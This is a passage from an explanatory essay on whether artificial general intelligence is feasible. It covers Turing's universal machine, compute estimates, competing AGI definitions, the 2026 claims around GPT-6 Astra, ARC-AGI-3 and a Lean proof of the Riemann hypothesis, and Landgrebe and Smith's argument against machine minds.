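# Is artificial general intelligence a realistic prospect? Feasibility, timelines, and the roles of software and hardware

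## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an artificial system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI, and a few think existing systems already qualify.

People who ask whether AGI is a realistic prospect may be asking whether such a system is possible at all, whether anyone could build it with software and hardware within reach, or when it will arrive. A confident answer to one of these questions usually doesn't answer the others, but it sounds as if it does, so the questions are easy to confuse.

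Artificial general intelligence could be possible in principle but out of reach in practice. In the theory of computation, a problem counts as computable if a machine with unlimited memory and time could work out the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build out of all the atoms in the universe. Someone could likewise hold that a program for the human mind exists mathematically but that no machine that fits in the universe could run it. Hardly anyone goes that far, since a brain weighing about a kilogram and a half does the job, but milder versions of this view are common. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, expects machines to reach human-level intelligence, but he does not expect large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots,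 to get there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports his reasons, which are that language models lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. He proposes a different software design instead.

Timing is a separate question from both. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", a close relative of AGI, was 2060. In a similar survey a year later, it was 2047. The laws of physics and the theory of computation did not change in the meantime, so the thirteen-year shift did not come from a discovery about what is possible in principle. Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the events that could bring on another "winter", a period in which AI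 research stagnates. Any of these could delay AGI by years without making it less possible.

### Turing and the universal machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the debate its modern form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. In one version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked about possibility, "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", and did not claim that any computer existing in 1950 would.

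He used "computer" to mean a machine that does what a human clerk does with a rule book and a supply of paper. It has a store, an executive unit and a control. The store holds the rules and the calculations, the executive unit performs single operations such as adding two numbers, and the control makes sure the machine follows the rules in the right order. The rules make up an algorithm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a "sequence of instructions" that completes a task when some machine carries them out. A program is an algorithm in a form that a computer can execute.

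In the 1930s, Turing worked out the idea that matters most for AGI. He imagined a simple device, now called a Turing machine, that moves along a tape of squares, each blank or marked with one symbol. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. Different tables make different machines, such as one for adding and another for finding primes.

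Turing then showed how to construct a single machine, called a universal machine, that can do the work of all the others. One part of its tape holds the coded rule table of the machine it imitates. Another part holds a running record of that machine's tape, position and state. The universal machine finds the rule that matches the latest entry in the record, writes the result as a new entry, and repeats. To imitate a different machine, it needs only a different table on its tape. A universal machine is therefore a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. Ordinary computers are universal machines, except that their time and memory are limited.

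This is why Turing could say that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. He pointed to the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never finished. It would have run on wheels and cards, at perhaps a hundredth of the speed of a slow computer of 1950, yet Babbage had all the essential ideas. So electricity, which brains and modern computers both use, cannot be what matters in theory. (The claim that the material does not matter to a mind either, known as substrate independence, goes a good deal further.)

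Universality means that if any digital computer could play the game well, any other could too, with suitable changes. It does not show that a computer can match a human mind, and Turing himself proved that no digital computer can solve certain problems. Since any digital computer could be adapted to do what another does, Turing restated his question as whether one particular computer could play the game if engineers gave it adequate storage, sufficient speed and an appropriate program. Storage and speed depend on hardware, and the program is software. Anyone who thinks AGI is possible but not yet achievable can be asked which of the three is missing.

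### The machine or the program

Turing gave a numerical answer. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, or bits. He leaned towards the low end, thought that higher thinking used only a small fraction of that storage, and would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000 bits, roughly a six-thousandth of that, though he considered 10⁷ quite feasible with existing techniques. Speed worried him even less, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

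Turing concluded that the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. That comes to about 1.1 billion digits, roughly the same as his storage figure of 10⁹ bits. He believed that within the same fifty years, by about 2000, computers with that much storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

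Turing admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and his figures are informed guesses. An ordinary desktop computer of 2000 did have about 10⁹ bits of working memory, but nobody had written a program that would make it play the imitation game to his standard. That failure alone doesn't show whether programming was the hard part, as he believed, or whether 10⁹ bits was far too few.

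The first researchers to organise under the name of artificial intelligence took the same side. In August 1955 John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked for support for a two-month study by ten people in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It conceded that the computers of the time might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

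That statement places the problem in the software, much as Turing had five years earlier. Unlike Turing, the Dartmouth group gave no figures for what a brain does or what a machine would need. But they saw that the software and hardware sides of the dispute are connected. They observed that trying every possible answer in order is one way to solve a well-defined problem, but an inefficient one. A poor algorithm can use up any machine's capacity, while a better one may solve the same problem on a machine that already exists. So "the computer is too small" and "the program is too wasteful" can describe the same failure. The group was bolder than Turing about timing. They thought a carefully selected team could make a significant advance on one or more of their problems in a single summer.

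### How people build an AI system today

Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, rather than having sixty people spend fifty years writing instructions. He hoped the child program would be fairly simple. The experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Rewards and punishments would do only part of the teaching, because the amount of information they give a pupil with no other source of instruction can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. The Dartmouth proposal included an item on "neuron nets", about how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts, and said the subject needed more theory.

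Present-day AI combines something like these two ideas. It is built on the neural network, a large mathematical formula that loosely resembles connected nerve cells. The network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a separate number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative, and passes the outcome on. A large network has hundreds of billions of weights, and they determine whether the same arrangement of units translates French, plays chess or produces gibberish.

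Engineers don't set the weights by hand, but write a comparatively short program that lays out the network, fills it with random weights and then trains it. In rough outline, the program trains a language model by feeding it a stretch of text and having it predict the next fragment of a word. The program measures the error by comparing the prediction with the actual next fragment. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and nudges the weight in that direction. The program repeats this an enormous number of times on text from books, websites and computer code, after which the weights hold what the network has learned. Developers usually train the network further on examples of good answers and with rewards for solving problems. Running the finished network, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference and ordinarily leaves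 the weights unchanged.

Most of what such a system can do is therefore stored in numbers that no person wrote. Engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to say what procedure they carry out. Turing expected something similar, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

All this takes a great deal of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the total size of a computation, while the similar-looking FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a machine.

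Most AI runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw video game images, which requires many small, largely independent calculations. The multiplications in a neural network are similar, so a GPU can do thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor can do only a few.

An invented but realistic case gives an idea of the quantities. Suppose that a network has 100 billion weights and uses all of them for every fragment of text. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so inference costs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per fragment. Training costs about three times as much per fragment, because the program must also work out the correction to each weight. Ten trillion fragments of training text then require

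6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and would need about 190 years to train the model alone. Ten thousand chips in a cluster would need a week if none ever had to wait for data, and in practice perhaps two or three. Inference takes far less computation. An answer of a thousand fragments takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one chip at full speed could perform in a fraction of a second, although the weights may not fit in a single chip's memory. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.6 × 10¹² bits, or 1,600 times the storage that Turing thought sufficient for his game.

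Training also changes what it means to say that software is the obstacle. In 1955 McCarthy and colleagues could treat machine capacity as sufficient, or nearly so, and the inability to write the programs as a separate problem. People still cannot write those programs themselves, but training searches for them automatically, using hardware on a scale that nobody had in 1955. With more chips, a developer can train a larger network on more text, which often produces better software. A better training method can produce the same software with fewer chips.

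## What would count as AGI, and whether it already exists

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which is close to the usual rough definition. His wording doesn't specify which humans he means, how well they do the task, or whether a machine that needs months of retraining for a new job counts as able to do it. People have settled these points differently, so the same machine can be AGI under one definition and far from it under another.

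### What the definitions demand

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions of AGI by two criteria. The first is whether a system must already be able to do its tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is the range of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

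OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only matches people doesn't meet this definition, and neither does one that needs a person to direct every step. But a system could meet it and still do many kinds of work badly, because the definition requires only "most". Taken literally, economically valuable work includes roofing and nursing, so a system without a robot body could qualify only if desk work makes up more than half of the total. Whether it does depends on whether work is measured by hours, wages or number of tasks. "Humans" presumably means people who do the work for a living, since outperforming an untrained person at surgery would be worth little.

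Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a far more abstract measure in 2007. For them, intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the range takes in every environment that a computer could simulate. They call it universal intelligence and write it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The formula doesn't refer to humans. It also sets no threshold for AGI, so it could be used to rank two machines but not to decide whether either one qualifies. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm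 finds the shortest program in every case.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern tests of human intelligence and divides intelligence into broad abilities made up of narrow ones, such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. The paper uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, so a system that scores zero on one of them can't score more than 90 per cent overall.

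GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, had such a blank in long-term memory. It scored zero because the testers switched off its external tools, which could have stored information for it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such tools as a way of masking a weakness with a strength. *A bad definition of AGI* replies that some real AGIs may work in that way and would then fail the test. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that in people, at least in rich countries, results on a handful of mental tests often predict academic and career success. A machine's abilities don't go together as a person's do, so the same results may mean something different for a machine.

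The computer scientist François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this measure, extensive knowledge alone does not make a system intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

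| Definition | Physical work | Learning on the job | Which human |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Included, read literally | Not mentioned | Presumably people who do the work |
| Hassabis | Left out | Included only so far as learning is itself a cognitive task | Unspecified |
| Legg and Hutter | Only as simulated environments | Rewarded wherever it helps | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Left out | Long-term memory, without external tools | A well-educated adult |
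| ARC Prize | Any skill, in principle | The whole of the definition | Unspecified; its test uses ordinary members of the public |

### Whether the term makes sense at all

Two 2026 papers argue that such definitions fail no matter how good machines become. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, think people mistake their own specialised abilities for general ones. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only by the standards of humans, who are bad at it. They think people overlook such limits because they can't perceive the tasks they are unable to do.

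They then require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable. They argue that a definition covering every computable task is not feasible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states roughly that no learning method beats the others on every possible problem. A definition limited to human tasks isn't consistent, since those tasks are a narrow selection and "general" implies a wider range. OpenAI's definition isn't assessable, because testers would have to keep adding tasks forever.

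Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in Turing's sense, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but it barely weakens the ordinary idea of AGI. Whether a machine could do nearly everything a person can do with their mind is still a good question, even if "general" is a poor word for it. The objection to Legg and Hutter is weaker than it looks, too, because the no-free-lunch theorem treats all problems alike, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simple ones. The formula can also score an agent that does badly in most environments.

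Goldfeder and colleagues do not think the machines themselves are impossible. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill the gaps in human skill. This is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, states the complaint mathematically. He argues that whether a system counts as AGI depends on a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. A claim to have built AGI that leaves these out is "not false but undefined". Suppose a machine scores 0.9 on office tasks and 0.2 on household tasks, and the pass mark is an average of 0.7. If four in five tasks are office tasks, the machine averages 0.76 and passes. If only two in five are, the same machine averages 0.48 and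 fails.

He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy the property. This depends on what "small" means. When scores run from 0 to 1, replacing one per cent of the tasks can't lower the average by more than 0.01, so a machine that passes comfortably will still pass. But a machine could lose the property if it barely passes, or if it fails when somebody slightly rewords every task.

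Majumdar's last result is that no procedure can certify AGI in all cases. It draws on Rice's theorem, which states that no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. AGI would be a property that only some programs have. But the theorem applies equally to sorting every list correctly, and programmers often prove that particular sorting programs are correct.

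The points that hold up in both papers are that "AGI" is vague and that people should say what they mean by it. But a vague word can still have clear cases. No particular number of words makes somebody fluent in French, yet most Parisians are fluent and a tourist with a phrasebook isn't. Similarly, a pocket calculator is not AGI by any human standard, while a machine that could learn any desk job as quickly as a new employee would be AGI by nearly all of them. The systems of 2026 fall between these two cases, where the vagueness of the term makes it hard to say whether they are AGI.

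### The claims of 2026

Early in the year, Chen and colleagues argued in a comment for the journal *Nature* that human-level AI already exists. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the comment as a sign of how confused the term has become, and they reject the idea that ability with language is enough. They point to a test attributed to Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Finding the coffee in a strange kitchen takes intelligence, but a machine might also fail because it has no hands, which would matter a good deal under OpenAI's definition but not under Hassabis's.

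The claims became more prominent in September, when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on this period as the one in which AGI was created, and added: "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Both companies profit if customers believe AGI has arrived. That doesn't make the claim false, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out on 10 September that neither man had given a definition or a test. Huang's opinion doesn't seem to have depended on Astra. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he had already said AGI was here when the best models scored below one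 per cent on the test that Astra later did so well on.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and long-standing critic of AI hype, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and of an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". But a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes his first reaction to the model itself, which was that Astra looked impressive and that several reports suggested a genuine advance.

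Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries. The consultancy Forrester, which holds that a "competent" AGI has arrived, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says that he helped develop the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, and that some of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. The criticism is partly fair, since hardly anyone could write a Pulitzer-quality book and we don't conclude that most people lack general intelligence. But it concerns only Marcus's standard and doesn't supply the evidence he said was missing.

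In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh says that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Another expert in the article, Johnson, thinks enthusiasts move "far too quickly" from particular tests to talk of an AGI era.

### ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and what the goal is, and then plan how to reach that goal. The games assume only very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and recorded how many actions they needed on each level. Because knowledge from books is of little use in these games, they reveal more about learning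 than an exam would.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. The set-ups used different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. A game can take hundreds of moves, and the model's weights don't change during play, so the only information it has about earlier moves is what the harness saves and includes in the next request.

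With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra writes notes and selects which to keep, and the rest of its reasoning is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the record of a long game so that earlier work stays available. The model is the same in both cases, so the gap in scores shows how much worse it does when it must rely on its notes.

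The detailed scores support this. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of effort, which control how much the model reasons before it moves. Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The two headline figures, 99.9 and 62.7, come from different levels. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter and 54.8 with the Standard harness. At "max", it scored 98.6 and 62.7 respectively. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were more than three times as fast.

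The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so its score is the fairer basis for comparing models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage the games under those conditions. The higher score is arguably better for comparing the model with people, because the human players had no notepad but didn't lose their train of thought after every move. The disagreement is much the same as the one over GPT-5's memory. Whether Astra gets credit for nearly all the games depends on whether one is judging the bare model or counting the surrounding software as part of the system.

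At the max setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency, and admits that it was wrong. But the run cost $17,332, enough to pay people for about 1,350 attempts at roughly $12.78 each.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but declines to call Astra AGI. Unlike most of life, the games are closed and predictable, with fixed goals and no chance events.

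### Results that a leaked test cannot explain

A more sceptical objection is that benchmark scores are weak evidence of ability, since a model may have seen the answers or the test may be defective. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that machines can't reach human-level intelligence, use audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro to support this objection. These benchmarks are collections of programming problems from real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of what is wrong, and it succeeds if its repair passes automatic checks.

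Scores on such tests can be too high or too low. The original programmers' repairs for many of the problems are on the public web, so they can end up in the training text, and the model may reproduce a repair without working it out. This makes the score too high, as do checks loose enough to pass repairs that don't work. Checks can also be so narrow that they reject working repairs, which makes the score too low. An audit that finds faults is therefore a good reason to distrust the score, but not always a reason to think less of the model. It also doesn't affect results obtained in other ways.

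The worry about remembered answers is serious. In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Marcus recounts in *Erdosgate* that the model had searched the web and found solutions others had already published. Bubeck later explained that he had wanted to show how well such tools help researchers navigate the literature.

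Memorisation is less of a concern with ARC-AGI-3, because Astra earned its scores on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish and had to discover their rules by playing. Some doubt remains, because developers can use the public games, which are similar, to prepare their models. New mathematical proofs are stronger evidence, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose inputs and outputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The hypothesis states that wherever the function equals zero, except at the negative even integers,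 the input's real part is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a proof that people could read. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program, the kernel, can check each step. The check could still mislead if the code proved a slightly different statement, relied on a hidden assumption or exploited a bug in the kernel.

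Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis well before the proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they wrote it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities the day after the release, reports that two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* had warned that no outsider had yet reported such a comparison, and the communities' report now provides one for the Riemann hypothesis.

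Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, checked for hidden assumptions. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Bugs are the hardest thing to exclude, so the volunteers used several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Older versions of both could not process the files because they didn't support one construction that the proof uses. An updated version of one accepted everything on the evening of the release, and the communities' statement the next day lists both among the checkers that had validated the proof. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with the help of an Anthropic product, but this is less troubling because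 dozens of other people compiled the code for themselves.

So the proof is almost certainly correct, but it is less clear whether it is Claude's. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced the technique with a long chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out that the chain's length had to be √X for a sum of length X, a suggestion that Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he guided Claude to the right situation and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he isn't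 yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

This is hard to explain as recall. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on his own proof, but it takes a different route, and he says it is far from ready. Experts also hadn't thought the problem was nearly solved. About five weeks earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said that it needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a possible date.

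Smaller results preceded the proof. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, had produced a new partial result on the zeta function as a by-product. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker statement, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even the weaker statement proved in his lifetime, and that the full proof is "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

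The claims about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, deserve more caution. OpenAI's September result concerned a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a paper on the version without such a force. Their result depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when the Hindustan Times reported on the paper. Until outsiders can check the certificate, the result is less well established.

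People disagree about how much a machine-checked proof reveals about general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, thinks the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible, because developers train models with rewards and need a way to tell good work from bad. Lean can check a proof automatically, whereas judging how well a wedding was planned is slow, expensive and subjective. The proof doesn't show how much human work is of each kind.

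### How far current systems meet the definitions

Brockman has the least support under OpenAI's own definition. The company's figures for Astra, which the AGI Society collected, include 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software; 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical command-line tasks; and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These scores don't compare Astra with human workers, and an expert might not get full marks either. But the tests cover the kind of work in which a program ought to have the greatest advantage, and the scores fall well short of showing that Astra outperforms people at most of it. The tests also leave out physical work.

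"Almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do" is a more favourable standard, and reasonable people can disagree about whether it has been met. Astra and Claude can do things that hardly any human can, but whether they have few gaps or many depends on how one counts tasks, as Majumdar points out. The standard of Hendrycks and colleagues is harder to meet because a single weak ability lowers the total, and a model good at mathematics may not have a dependable long-term memory. ARC Prize's definition requires any skill a human can acquire, and Astra has met the efficiency standard in one narrow family of games.

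The AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests. The comparison has gaps. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI attributed its Navier–Stokes proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra only to formalise and verify it. The warning is even more relevant to the later Riemann proof, because Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude, which belongs to another company. So far nobody has shown that a single system can play the games and produce both proofs.

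## The argument that a machine can match a physical brain

Whether or not the systems of 2026 count as AGI, there is a general argument that some machine could. It starts from the fact that one physical object, the human brain, already has human-level intelligence:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Like any other physical system, it follows physical laws.
3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
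4. So a universal computer can simulate a human brain, and nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing what a brain does.

Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does some of our thinking will reject the first step. Most scientists accept the first two steps, and so do the critics discussed below. The third step is a conjecture called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

### From physics to computation

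In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed that a machine like Turing's can compute anything that a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. The physicist David Deutsch extended this thesis from procedures to physical systems, which include brains, in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He claimed that a universal computer working in finite steps can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. By "perfectly" he meant that if someone prepares and measures the computer and the system in corresponding ways, every result has the same probability for both, so no experiment could tell them apart.

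An ordinary Turing machine can't perfectly simulate a physical object under Newtonian physics. A particle's position can have infinitely many decimal places, so even a simple object has more possible states than there are finite inputs to a computer. The machine can only approximate the object, though to any desired accuracy. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and proved that it can perfectly simulate any real system with a finite-dimensional state space, which means roughly that measurements can tell only finitely many of its states apart. The quantum computer could simulate a perfectly isolated system only to a very high accuracy, but real objects always exchange some heat with their surroundings, and Deutsch showed that the resulting blur makes an exact match possible.

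This result shows that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, but Deutsch said the question of whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He offered some support for the principle by arguing that, if the accepted theory of black holes is right, anything enclosed by a surface of limited area has a limited number of distinguishable states. That would include a brain. But he saw nothing paradoxical in the idea of a physical process that computes something no Turing machine can. The basic postulates of quantum theory don't rule out such a process, though nobody has found one.

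The argument about brains needs much less than Deutsch's principle. It concerns only one kind of object, and the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Neurons are warm and noisy, and the same neuron responds a little differently to the same stimulus on different occasions, so thinking can hardly depend on the fiftieth decimal place of a voltage. A simulation whose errors are smaller than this noise would differ from the brain about as much as the brain differs from itself from one occasion to the next. An ordinary computer would also do in principle, because it can carry out any quantum computer's calculation, though perhaps far more slowly. (Whether the brain relies on quantum effects is a separate question.)

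People sometimes object to the last step that a simulated storm doesn't make anybody wet. But a simulated calculator really adds, and a brain contributes to a conversation or a proof by sending signals, which a computer can also send to a loudspeaker or a robot arm. It's harder to say whether a simulated brain would be conscious, but the usual definitions of AGI don't require consciousness.

If all this is right, a program that matches a human brain exists in the mathematical sense, but the argument doesn't show that anyone can find it.

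### The missing equations

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that nobody will ever build a machine that matches the human brain. They made the case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, and defend it against the argument from physics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). They are materialists and don't claim that the mind is anything more than physical processes. They object that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system only if somebody has an adequate model of it.

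Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in equations, from complex systems, which include human beings and their environment. Complex systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, respond to several interacting forces and behave differently in different contexts, and even the set of states they can be in changes. Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics can describe such systems only partly and for limited purposes, and that therefore no program can reproduce human intelligence.

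They make three replies to the argument from physics. One is that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is unproven, which is true, and that physics provides good models mainly of artificial or idealised situations. Another is that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. In quantum mechanics, the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

turns the state of an isolated system now into its state after a time t. Here ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies and forces in the system. For a brain, H and the starting state would have to cover about 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the environment, because a brain is never isolated. Nobody has that information or any way of measuring it. Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one course of events and would not be able to predict an open environment.

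They are surely right that nobody will copy a brain particle by particle. But this doesn't rule out a coarser model, and the argument from physics doesn't require such a copy to be feasible. Their last reply seems weaker to me, because a simulation that reacted to its surroundings exactly as a brain does would be as intelligent as the brain, even if it predicted those surroundings badly.

Landgrebe and Smith respond similarly to an argument from neural networks. The universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is such a function from what a person perceives to what they do, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorems, but point out that the theorems don't show whether training will find the right weights, and that they apply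 only to a fixed function, which a person's behaviour may not be. They are right about training, so the theorems can't show that AGI is achievable. The objection about fixed functions is weaker, because the network's input can include a record of what has happened so far, which lets the same function respond differently as circumstances change.

### Learning from a past that may not repeat

The most technical part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one example of it for a long time gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. In an undisturbed bottle of water, each molecule eventually spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so tracking one molecule for long enough gives the same picture as a snapshot of them all. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means that

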